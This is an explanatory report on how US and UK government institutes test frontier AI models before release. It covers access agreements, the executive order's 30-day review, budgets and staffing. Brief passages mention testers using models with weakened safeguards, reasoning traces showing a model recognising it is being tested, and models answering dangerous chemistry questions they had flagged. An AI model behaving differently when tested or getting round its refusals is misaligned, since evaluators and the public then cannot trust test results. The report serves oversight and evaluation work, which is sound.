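# Government Testing of Frontier AI Models: Whether National Institutes Can Keep Pace with Releases

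## What government AI testing institutes are

A government AI testing institute is a public body that measures what the most capable AI models can do, often before the public can use them. The two best known are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in Britain. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that also handles weights, measures and instrument calibration. Since autumn 2026 CAISI's full name has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, but this report uses the older name because it is easier to follow across the years.

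Both institutes date from the same week of November 2023, and both rely heavily on companies' willingness to let them test unreleased models.

### Frontier models and evaluations

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. The same model may write software, answer questions about chemistry and book a flight, so nobody can list all its uses before release, and testers have to pick a few abilities to examine. They also have to start again with each new generation of models, because the frontier moves. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* counts Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic as the five major frontier developers in the United States. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Z.ai also release strong models, often with open weights that anyone can download and run.

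An evaluation is a planned test in which the tester gives such a model tasks, records what it does and scores the result. The simplest kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that works like a standardized exam. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes one called DualChem, which the company Scale AI built with CAISI. It has 600 chemistry questions that experts curated and PhD-level evaluators reviewed. The questions are deliberately ambiguous. For example, a method for synthesizing a protein can be used for good or bad ends. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were right about half the time, and the best scored roughly 67%. Scale also found that when models flagged a question as potentially dangerous, they still answered it in most cases.

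DualChem measures both how much chemistry a model can do and how it behaves when the chemistry might be harmful. A model that refuses every dangerous question will look harmless in a test of its behavior, regardless of its ability, but someone may find a way around its refusals. Testers therefore often want a version with weakened refusals or filters. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reported that developers frequently provide CAISI with models that have reduced or removed safeguards.

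Neither measurement tells a government how much more dangerous the model makes a person. The word for that is uplift: the help a model gives beyond what its user already knows. A model could do well on questions that a novice might have looked up in a library, and the uplift would be close to nothing. Measuring it properly means comparing people who have the model with similar people who do not, and the methods are still unsettled. In November 2026 the agency opened a first draft of guidance for public comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), with a deadline of February 22. ("SI" is the federal government's new term for AI.)

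AI agents, which carry out a chain of steps by themselves, are even harder to test, because checking only the last step can be misleading. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who works on agent evaluations, gives the example of booking a flight. Older methods would check whether the final booking was correct but miss a huge mistake the agent made along the way.

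These scores are better evidence of what a model can do than of what it can't. A model that completes a hacking task in a test can do that task, but one that fails may be weak, or the testers may have given it poor instructions, too few tools or too little computing time. Evaluators call the work of bringing out a model's full ability elicitation, and a low score means little unless readers know how much of that work the testers did. Each score also belongs to one saved version of the model, called a checkpoint, which may differ from the version the developer releases.

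### Why a government would run its own tests

Developers test their models first and know them best. Many publish the results in a system card, a document that accompanies the model. A second round of tests at public expense therefore needs a justification.

Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister who launched the UK institute, based his case for it on developers' self-interest. He said the public would no longer have to rely on technology firms "marking their own homework" (Jersey Evening Post, *AI Safety Institute will make UK a 'global hub', Rishi Sunak says*). A developer that earns money from a release also chooses the tests, decides what counts as passing and writes up the results. This can go wrong even if everyone in the company is honest, because staff may tend to resolve doubtful cases in favour of release.

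Some AI companies hire outside evaluators, but the Associated Press points out that the companies can limit those evaluators' access and dispense with their evaluations. A government institute is better placed because no developer pays its staff. Where access is voluntary, however, a developer that dislikes the institute's questions can still decline to send its next model.

The second reason is that governments have knowledge that testers need. To test whether a model would help someone make a chemical weapon, a tester has to know which steps are difficult, and governments keep some of that knowledge secret. CAISI's remit includes coordinating with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, described the DualChem partnership to FedScoop as an exchange in which his company knew how to build evaluations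 and the government knew the risks. The government chose to start with chemistry.

Fenkell also argued that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones. A model trained on the questions can score well without having the ability they were meant to measure. Scale has an interest in this argument because it sells testing to governments, but the argument is sound. A private set of questions stays useful for longer, and a public body can use the same set to test several rival companies' models, including unreleased ones that a competing developer would struggle to test.

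Institutes also test models whose makers have no agreement with the testing government. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, according to NIST, and later assessed GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on June 16. A federal agency deciding whether to allow such a model on its computers might reasonably want a more reliable assessment than the maker's own.

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives the institute's founding mission as to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. This is another reason for governments to test models, and it would hold even if every developer were scrupulous, because ministers who first hear about a new ability on release day have no time to prepare for it.

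In the same Associated Press article, Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asked what role government testing plays if officials also encourage the largest companies to build internal evaluation systems or hire outside evaluators. The question is fair, because a government team that only reruns a developer's own benchmarks adds little beyond an official endorsement. Its work is worth funding when it has something the developer lacks: secret knowledge, unseen tests, a common standard across companies, or freedom to report an unwelcome result. That freedom requires independence from politicians as well as from companies.

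### Standards body, evaluator, regulator

CAISI has no power to decide whether AI models are safe, although people often describe it as the agency that does. That description confuses three jobs that another industry may give to a single agency. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, for example, crash-tests cars, publishes what it learns and sets national safety standards that manufacturers must meet. In American AI policy these jobs are separate, and the job of setting mandatory standards for frontier models is mostly unfilled.

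A standards body writes down how to measure something, so that two laboratories testing the same thing get comparable answers. NIST does this for AI. NIST AI 800-3, for example, covers the statistics of testing language models, and NIST summarizes it as a call for evaluators to adopt an explicit model for analyzing their results. NIST's AI work also feeds into industry's own standards. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*, one group in a consortium that NIST runs will prepare "zero drafts", early texts for a standards process led by the private sector, and companies can ignore the standards that result.

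An evaluator runs the tests. It needs access to models, people who can write and operate difficult tasks, and computers to run them on. It produces findings about particular models, such as whether a model can break into a certain kind of simulated network.

A regulator can act on such a finding against the company's wishes. It can forbid a release, order a change or impose a fine.

CAISI evaluates AI systems and does some of the work of a standards body. The mission list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* includes helping to write guidelines and voluntary standards, making voluntary agreements with developers, and leading unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security. These evaluations are to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The center also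 evaluates foreign systems for security holes and covert malicious behavior. The list gives it no power to stop a release, and its mission includes representing American interests abroad "to guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

Tom's Hardware reported that, as of May 2026, the center also lacked permanent legal standing and draft bills to grant it had not passed. Executive Order 14409 opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation" (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

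A CAISI finding has an effect only if someone else acts on it. The developer may strengthen a safeguard or delay a launch, another agency may refuse to buy the model, or a regulator may take up the finding under an existing law. Testing by CAISI does not mean that it has approved a model, even if a company's announcement implies that it does. The UK institute began in the same position, because Sunak's 2023 testing deal with the companies was voluntary. He said at the time that "binding requirements" would probably be necessary later.

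### From 2023 to the renaming of 2026

Sunak announced the British institute in late October 2023, a week before its launch, according to the Jersey Evening Post, and the American announcement followed within days. Sandle and Shepardson's *US to launch its own AI safety institute* reported on November 1, 2023 that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had promised a body to evaluate the known and emerging risks of frontier models. The U.S. Department of Commerce gave NIST the job of setting it up, according to its announcement, *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. The institute's initial remit, according to MeriTalk's *NIST to Launch AI Safety Institute*, covered standards for the safety, security and testing of models, standards for authenticating AI-generated content through watermarks, and testing environments where researchers could study emerging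 risks.

On November 2, the British government published its plan for the AI Safety Institute as Sunak closed a two-day international summit at Bletchley Park. The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, whose chair, Ian Hogarth, stayed on. Government Business' *UK launches AI Safety Institute* describes a plan to test models before and after release for risks ranging from bias and misinformation to unlikely but extreme dangers. In February 2025, the institute was renamed the AI Security Institute.

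The American institute also dropped "safety" from its name four months later. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to NIST. In a statement reproduced in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, the department criticized censorship and regulations "used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would no longer face such limits. The institute's list of duties now gives higher priority to foreign systems and competition with other countries, and it no longer includes the watermarking work of 2023. The testing changed less than the rhetoric, and Tom's Hardware judges that the core function is still largely the same, which is to evaluate frontier models for cyber, biological and chemical risks.

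The Trump administration's government-wide AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, gave CAISI the lead in assessing models that bear on national security and made it part of an "AI evaluations ecosystem". The plan also asked regulators to explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI, which would give test results some force without making CAISI a regulator. By March 2026 CAISI's priorities had expanded well beyond testing. Slides from NIST (2026) list secure deployment, the spread of AI through the American economy, the adoption of American AI abroad and tracking competition with China.

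The center's latest change of name has little to do with testing. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order requiring federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" on websites and in reports, letters and policy documents (White House, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026). Trump had complained a week earlier that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*. NIST revised its general page on AI on September 30, and the page is now titled *Super intelligence*. The center was using its present name by October 12, when CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* appeared.

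The term "superintelligence" (SI) can confuse readers who know its older meaning, a system far beyond human ability in nearly everything. The order defines SI as the same technologies that existing law covers under "artificial intelligence", so an "SI evaluation" is an ordinary AI evaluation. Agencies do not have to rewrite old documents, and both names of the center still appear side by side on NIST's site.

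### The question of pace

An institute keeps up with the companies if it can test the models that matter, in enough depth and early enough for the result to affect a decision.

The first part is coverage, the share of frontier models released in a given period that an institute tested before release. Edwards reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but that headline figure does not show its coverage, because one model may account for several evaluations, some evaluations took place after release, and the figure leaves out the models that CAISI never tested.

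Depth is harder to measure, but one can still ask specific questions about a test. Did the testers have a version of the model with reduced safeguards? How close was the checkpoint they tested to the released model? Did they have time to improve their elicitation after a disappointing first run, or did they run a benchmark only once?

The useful measure of timing is the evaluation window, the time between an evaluator's first working access to a model and the model's release. How early an evaluation must come depends on whose decision it informs. A developer can add a safeguard or postpone a launch only if it learns of a problem before release, and a model released with open weights cannot be recalled. A government buyer has longer, because a test of a model already on the market can still change the decision to buy it. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which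 handles much federal purchasing, to support evaluations at the point of procurement.

An institute with a fixed staff usually has to trade off how many models it tests, how thoroughly it tests each one, and how quickly it finishes. If it tests every release, each model gets less attention, and a team that spends two months on one model may finish after the public has begun to use it.

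## Obtaining a model before its release

An evaluator cannot begin testing until a developer gives it a working model, and no federal law requires developers to provide one before release. The U.S. government relies instead on two voluntary routes. CAISI has signed agreements with individual companies since 2024. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, added a second route for models with advanced hacking abilities and gave the central role to the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's code-breaking and network-security agency.

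### Agreements between CAISI and the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI were the first to sign memorandums of understanding with CAISI, in August 2024, when it was still the U.S. AI Safety Institute. A memorandum of understanding is a written statement of intentions and usually not a binding contract. Communications of the ACM's *OpenAI, Anthropic to Share their Models with the U.S. Government* describes access to new models before and after their public release. In an announcement quoted by a trade article on longform.social, the institute also promised to collaborate closely with the UK institute in giving the companies feedback on "potential safety improvements to their models".

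According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out some frontier companies. They applied to "major new models", which makes it unclear whether they covered a series of smaller upgrades that add up to a large one.

CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. It had already renegotiated its two older agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, to match the Commerce Secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* said those partnerships are "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs".

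NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* outlines the terms. CAISI can test models before and after their public release. Later testing is useful because users often find new ways to get more out of a model once it is available. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced safeguards. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, where testers can draw on classified government knowledge. Specialists from other agencies can take part in the tests, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from across the government that CAISI convenes. CAISI has tested some advanced models that their developers had still not released by May 2026.

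Microsoft's commitments went somewhat beyond the general terms. According to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*, the company promised to work with government scientists on tests that probe for unexpected behavior and to develop shared datasets and procedures for evaluating its models.

NIST's announcement says that the agreements "enable" evaluation. It mentions no minimum testing period, no number of models that a company must submit and no penalty for withholding one.

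Meta was the only large American developer without an agreement. In June 2026, Engadget's *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models*, citing the New York Times, said that officials had been emailing the company to ask for its models. A Meta spokesperson replied that "we hope to sign the agreement soon". Neither Meta nor any other company appears to have been announced since then as the sixth to sign. Meta did attend a White House meeting in August about testing under the executive order, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

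### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

According to Fortune (2026), the administration began considering the order after Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model with such strong hacking abilities that the company limited its release. Section 3 of the order covers access to such models.

The section opens by assigning the work to three officials: the Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Defense Secretary) acting through the NSA, and the Secretary of Homeland Security acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They had 60 days to complete it and had to consult several others, including the Commerce Secretary, acting through the director of NIST.

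Clause (a) requires these officials to build a classified benchmarking process that measures the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. They must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The NSA Director must make "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the director of CISA and other representatives of the Department of War.

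The phrase "such a determination" is ambiguous. Read strictly, it refers to the threshold, because that is the only thing the previous sentence requires anyone to determine. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, a law firm briefing by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, takes it to mean the decision on each model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA Director sets the standard and then applies it with no outside check. Under either reading, the NSA will probably compare each model with the threshold, because somebody has to and the order names nobody else.

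Clause (b) calls for a voluntary framework that lets developers ask the government whether a model under development counts as covered. Under the framework, developers can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, under conditions that protect confidentiality and intellectual property and guard against hackers and disloyal insiders. They can also work with the government to choose "trusted partners", organisations that receive the model early, for example to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

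Under clause (c), none of this authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A developer can therefore release a covered model without the government's permission, and the order gives the government no power to stop the release.

The order counts the 30 days back from the date on which the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Public release may come much later, but many summaries describe the 30 days as a period before public release. Newsday, for example, wrote that the government would vet models for up to a month "before their public release". If a developer gives the government access on September 1, gives the model to banks and utilities on September 21, and releases it to everyone on October 15, the government has 20 days by the order's count, but 44 days pass before public release. The order does not say how long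 the stage with trusted partners should last, or whether government testers keep their access during it. The 30 days are also a maximum, because the order says "up to", so a developer that offers one week still complies.

NIST's role is also limited. The opening lines require consultation with Commerce and NIST on both the benchmark and the framework, but clause (a) names neither among the bodies the NSA Director is to consult on a determination. The order never mentions CAISI, although NIST had described the center a month earlier as industry's primary point of contact in the government for testing. The NSA can ask CAISI for help, and CAISI's agreements let other agencies join its tests. But CAISI, the civilian center that has tested these companies' models since 2024, has no assured say in which models count as covered.

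### Ninety, fourteen or thirty days

Trump was due to sign an earlier version of the order on May 21 but called off the signing hours beforehand. That draft, which Gizmodo obtained, would have let companies give the government access up to 90 days before a wider release. Some of the companies wanted a shorter period, "such as 14 days", according to sources in a news report carried by The Portland Medium. The period in the signed order is 30 days.

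According to the same news report, the case for an early look is that advanced models can make cyberattacks much more powerful, and a government that sees one in advance has time to prepare its defenses. Administration officials disagreed about how far to go, and LaCasse, in *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity*, relays a Politico account of three camps. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth led one that wanted tighter restrictions because foreign adversaries might use such models as weapons. White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted companies to voluntarily give the government a first look. The third camp included David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, who put innovation first.

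Opponents of the order worried that a long review would slow American companies down. According to CyberScoop, Trump told reporters that he delayed the order "because I didn't like certain aspects of it" and said it could hurt American companies competing with China. A source in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) said that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted". People familiar with the matter told Semafor that Sacks and technology executives including Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had helped persuade the White House to drop the draft, while OpenAI supported it.

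The complaint about delay has some merit. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A company releasing models at that pace could have had several in 90-day reviews at once, and some would have been nearly obsolete when their reviews ended.

Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* interprets the shorter period partly as a response to concern, in the White House and in industry, that the order could lead to too much federal regulation. The clause that rules out licensing was already in the May draft, PPC Land reported, so it had not been enough to calm that concern.

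After the signing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the order "gets the balance right", and Anthropic called it an important step. Sean Cooksey of the lobbying firm BGR called the cut from 90 to 30 days "a minor win" for the industry. The only other notable difference the firm found between the two texts was that the signed order listed the Commerce Secretary above NIST's director among those to consult. Cooksey concluded that Trump had signed "practically the same document" and that people still feared a voluntary system would become mandatory.

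The bargaining was over the maximum length of a voluntary review, so a developer that wanted 14 days can still offer 14. The maximum probably matters more for the expectation it sets, because officials can now cite a presidential order when they ask for a month, but not when they ask for three.

### The August framework

Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the White House said it had finished the framework by its deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. The White House has not published the text, so the known terms come mainly from people whom officials briefed on August 4.

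Those people told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. Closed-source here means that the developer does not release the model's weights. The order does not require models to be closed-source, so the framework narrows the group of covered models. It may also widen the group, because "national security risks" could include more than hacking. The same people said that the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

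The framework sets stricter rules for the 30-day review. It limits government employees' access to the models, requires secure storage and calls for detailed logs of who uses them. Officials from various parts of the administration will take part in the review, with no single office in charge. At the briefing, officials reportedly encouraged companies to share versions as close as possible to the public release rather than early ones.

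Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials also told companies they were considering whether to include open-weight models in the framework. A month later, in September, sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that they still did not know how a company should approach the government, who would review its model or how officials would define "covered". One source said the government was in effect telling companies "you know what I mean".

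A company training a new model therefore has to guess whether the framework applies to it. The largest companies can ask someone at the White House, but a smaller one may not know whom to ask.

### Where a voluntary system can fail

The Congressional Research Service says the order could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

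So far, few large developers have refused outright. Forlini reports that the government worked closely with OpenAI before the July 9 release of GPT-5.6, and that Google said it had given officials early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber. A less visible risk is that companies outside the briefings will never volunteer. Semafor reported industry concern that companies might stay out because they knew too little about the framework.

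Companies have reasons to cooperate even though the order contains no penalty. Levi and colleagues warn that a developer that stays out could find it harder to win government contracts, get early access to federal cybersecurity resources or become a trusted partner. According to a source in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework depends on companies that want to be in the government's "good graces".

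The government can also act outside the framework. In mid-June 2026, less than three weeks after Trump signed the order, it told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on national security grounds. Anthropic blocked access for everyone to ensure it complied, according to Engadget. Forlini describes the measure as export controls and says the government then worked with the company to strengthen security before the models became available again. Developers will remember this when deciding whether to volunteer their next model, which may make them more willing to cooperate but also makes it harder to call their cooperation entirely voluntary.

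The order's criteria are a more serious problem because the threshold measures only cyber capabilities, so a model could be unusually helpful with biological weapons and stay below it. CAISI's agreements partly fill this gap, since the center also tests for biological and chemical risks, but they apply only to the companies that have signed.

The larger omission is open-weight models, which the framework leaves out of review before release even though nobody can recall the weights afterwards. It also says that nothing in it should restrict these models after release. In October 2026, Meta released Muse Spark Open, which it calls the most powerful open-source model from the United States, according to The News International's *Meta releases Muse Spark for Mac-optimized AI*. The framework does not cover this model, and Meta has no known agreement with CAISI.

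Neither route covers strong Chinese models. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", which come from the Chinese companies Moonshot and Alibaba. He is right that a request from Washington would achieve little with those companies, so CAISI can test such models only after their release.

The length of the review is hardest to judge from the text because the order sets a maximum but no minimum. The order also does not require a developer to wait for results. If the testers find something worrying on day 29 and need another week to confirm it, the developer may postpone the release as a courtesy or go ahead with it.

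Defenders of the voluntary approach can reply that cooperation brings access that a legal mandate might not. A company legally required to submit its model could comply by handing over the finished product with every filter on and answering no questions. CAISI's partners have frequently supplied models with reduced safeguards and let it test models that were not on the market. NIST says it drafted the agreements to be flexible enough to respond quickly as AI advances, which is harder with a statute. The Congressional Research Service expects that participating companies may collaborate more closely with the agencies on security.

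Testers learn much more when a developer's engineers help them, which is a good argument for voluntary cooperation. But voluntary cooperation doesn't give testers access to models whose developers decline to take part, and a law could require a minimum level of access while still letting companies offer more. Voluntary access can also lapse. According to ITPro, Anthropic did not give UK AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release testing of its models. Later that month, the White House reportedly asked both Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the British institute until U.S. authorities had tested them. In 2024, the American institute had planned to collaborate closely with the British one on its feedback to the same two companies.

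### What an access agreement should settle

Testers may learn little about a model even when its developer gives them access, so they should settle the details of that access before testing starts.

The agreement should name the checkpoint and require the developer to report any later changes, since developers often keep adjusting a model until shortly before release. The August request for versions close to release leaves less room for such changes, but also less time to fix whatever the testers find. Testers could get an early checkpoint for building and debugging the tests, then a nearly final one for the scores that count.

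Testers need both the normal version of a model and one with reduced safeguards, and they should ask how the developer weakened the safeguards. Retraining the model so that it stops refusing requests may also change its abilities, in which case the scores would apply to a slightly different system. Switching off a separate filter avoids this problem because it leaves the model itself unchanged.

Rate limits, which cap how many requests a tester can send in a given time, can determine whether a test is possible. Suppose an institute has 200 hacking tasks, wants ten attempts at each, and needs 300 requests per attempt. That makes 600,000 requests. At 100 requests a minute, the test takes a little over four days, but at ten a minute it takes almost 42 days, which is longer than the period in the executive order. The agreement should also start the testing period when the testers' access works,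 so that they don't lose a week to broken accounts.

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and developers often hide it from users or show only a summary. Evaluators should ask for the full text because it can show whether a model failed a task because it lacked the knowledge or because a tool broke halfway through. Sometimes it also shows that the model had identified the task as a test. The text is an imperfect record of how the model reached its answer, but without it evaluators have only the final result. Developers have commercial reasons to refuse, since a rival could use the reasoning to train a competing model, so evaluators may have to accept strict rules on who can read it.

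The order's conditions mostly protect the developer's secrets, but the evaluator also has to keep its test questions from the developer, and some of them may be classified. Running the model on secure government computers would keep the questions from the company, though the company would have to trust the government with its most valuable property. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers. According to Edwards, CAISI began working with the nonprofit OpenMined in March 2026 on testing methods that keep data confidential. These methods might eventually ease the problem.

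Developers have more reason to resist the evaluator's right to publish than any other term of the agreement. Even if a company agrees to publication, the evaluator's own government may not want the findings published. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. A sensible clause would give the developer a fixed number of days to request the removal of trade secrets and dangerous technical detail, then let the evaluator publish its findings even if the developer disliked them.

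## Staffing and funding the U.S. center

To test the models it has access to, CAISI needs staff, computers and, for some of the work, rooms where staff can handle secret information. Congress gives it $10 million a year for all this, according to the Associated Press. The center has had trouble keeping even its top job filled.

### What a testing team needs

Much of the work is software engineering. Machine-learning engineers connect the model to the tools it will use in a test, run each task many times, and find out whether a failure came from the model or from their own setup. They also do most of the elicitation. Specialists in hacking, biology and chemistry write the tasks and judge the answers, because few engineers can tell whether a proposed synthesis would work. Measurement scientists work out whether a difference between two scores could be due to chance.

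NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated on September 30, 2026, describes six small teams: Agent Security, Applied Systems, Chem/Bio, Cyber, Frontier Assessment and Partnerships. Frontier Assessment works with developers on tests before release. It also compares American models with foreign ones, writes briefings for officials and builds the infrastructure for tests that must be done quickly. The AI Action Plan gave the center seventeen tasks, so the people who test unreleased models have much other work to do.

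The center can rent computing power fairly quickly, but it is expensive. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* estimates that evaluating and experimenting on existing models takes "millions of dollars a year in compute", depending on the size of the effort. That is far less than the tens or hundreds of millions it can cost to train a large model from scratch, but it is a lot for an organization with $10 million.

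Tests that draw on classified knowledge also need staff with security clearances and rooms built to prevent eavesdropping. A clearance often takes months, because investigators look into a person's finances, foreign contacts and past. The rooms are slow to build too, though an agency that already has one can lend it. The center can keep working during both delays because, according to the Federation of American Scientists, much of the work of assessing a model's security needs no classified information. A new employee can start on that work while waiting for a clearance.

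### Why hiring is slow

In December 2025, NIST advertised for an AI research scientist at CAISI with a salary of $120,579 to $195,200. The top of that range was the cap on most federal salaries that year. According to the Federation of American Scientists, new PhDs who join AI companies frequently receive twice the federal cap in total compensation, and senior researchers receive five times the cap or more. At the 2025 cap, that comes to about $390,000 for new PhDs and at least $976,000 for senior researchers.

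Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made the same point at a House hearing in July 2026. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports his view that the experts needed for testing could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted the center to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", in which they would accept lower pay for a limited time rather than a whole career.

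Federal hiring procedures add to the delay. NIST has used direct-hire authority to recruit cyber specialists for the center and to fill a post testing biological models. This authority lets an agency skip parts of the usual competitive process when it faces a "severe shortage of candidates". Even a quick appointment takes longer than most tests. The research scientist job was open to applicants for 25 days, after which the center still had to choose someone, vet them and wait for them to leave their old job. Executive Order 14409 gives the government at most 30 days with a covered model, so the center has to hire testers before it sees the model.

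Every employee must be a U.S. citizen, and staff generally work in person in Washington or San Francisco. The San Francisco office is near many of the people the center wants to hire, but the citizenship rule excludes the many foreign researchers among them.

Conflict-of-interest rules are harder on AI researchers than on most applicants. Federal law bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, and AI companies pay their staff partly in shares. A recruit who owns shares in a developer would normally have to sell them or avoid working on that company's models. Shares in a private company can be hard to sell at short notice, and their owner may expect them to be worth much more in a few years. A recruit may therefore lose more by giving up shares than by taking a lower salary.

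The Federation of American Scientists notes that many top researchers have sought university jobs at drastically lower salaries because they wanted more freedom in their research. It argues that a government laboratory could attract such people by letting them work on important problems and publish the results. CAISI is in a poor position to make that offer because, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the administration stopped it in June 2026 from publishing its assessments of models.

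By the end of September 2026, all six teams were "not hiring at this time". NIST gave no reason. The center had cited a severe shortage of candidates when it was recruiting, but now even qualified citizens willing to take the pay cut had no vacancies to apply for.

### A flat budget and an unknown headcount

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous fiscal years, FedScoop reported. But its work has grown, from no agreements with developers at the start of fiscal 2024 to five by May 2026.

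Some estimates of its funding are higher because they include a second source. In July 2024 the General Services Administration announced $10 million for the institute from a federal fund for upgrading agencies' technology (GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024)). Transformer describes this money as a loan split across two years and therefore puts the center's funding for 2026 at about $15 million. This probably explains why the Associated Press puts the UK institute's budget at eight times the center's, while Transformer puts it at almost six times. Both ratios imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

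A figure of $55 million has also circulated, but it is misleading because only $10 million of it is set aside for CAISI. *NIST Receives $55 Million for AI Safety Standards and Research* (Almeida, 2026) assigns the other $45 million to AI research at NIST. Almeida lists the AI Safety Institute's work under that larger amount, although the institute had become CAISI the year before, so some of the $45 million might support related testing.

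No official headcount for the center appears to be public for any year. Transformer reports that the UK institute has more than three times as many staff. The budget allows a rough estimate of how many people CAISI can afford. If each employee earns $158,000, the middle of the range in the 2025 advertisement, and benefits and overheads add a third, each costs about $210,000 a year. At that rate, $10 million pays for 47 employees if the center buys nothing else, or 33 if it spends $3 million on computing. The true number could be higher, because the loan adds to the budget and other organizations may pay some of the people who work with the center.

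Staff losses are equally hard to count. The Associated Press mentions departures from the center but gives no number. NIST as a whole lost employees in 2025, when the Trump administration was cutting the federal workforce, but there seems to be no public record of how many of them had tested AI models. Even a few departures would matter to a team of this size, especially if someone who left was the only person who knew how to run a particular test.

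### Turnover at the top

Elizabeth Kelly, an economic policy adviser in the Biden White House, became the center's first director in February 2024 and left in early 2025, around the change of administration. The Commerce Department called her a "driving force" behind Biden's executive order on AI, according to FedScoop's *Raimondo announces picks for U.S. AI Safety Institute’s director, CTO*.

Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, became the center's director in April 2026, but the White House forced him out after four days. His replacement, Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in the first Trump administration, resigned in July after three months. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* reported that the Commerce Department confirmed Fall's departure without giving a reason. Fall was the third testing chief the administration had lost in about a year, according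 to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*.

Arvind Raman, the director of NIST and a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, then became acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The Commerce Department said at the time that a permanent director could follow within weeks, according to Straight Arrow News. On November 8 the Associated Press reported that Raman was still doing both jobs, and no appointment appears to have followed by December. Because the center reports directly to the head of NIST, Raman has for months held both the center's top job and the job that oversees it.

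The officials above him have changed too. CNA relayed a report that Commerce Secretary Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage the center. One of them, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, lost his post on November 19, according to IT Brew's *Changes in the White House and throughout the sector*.

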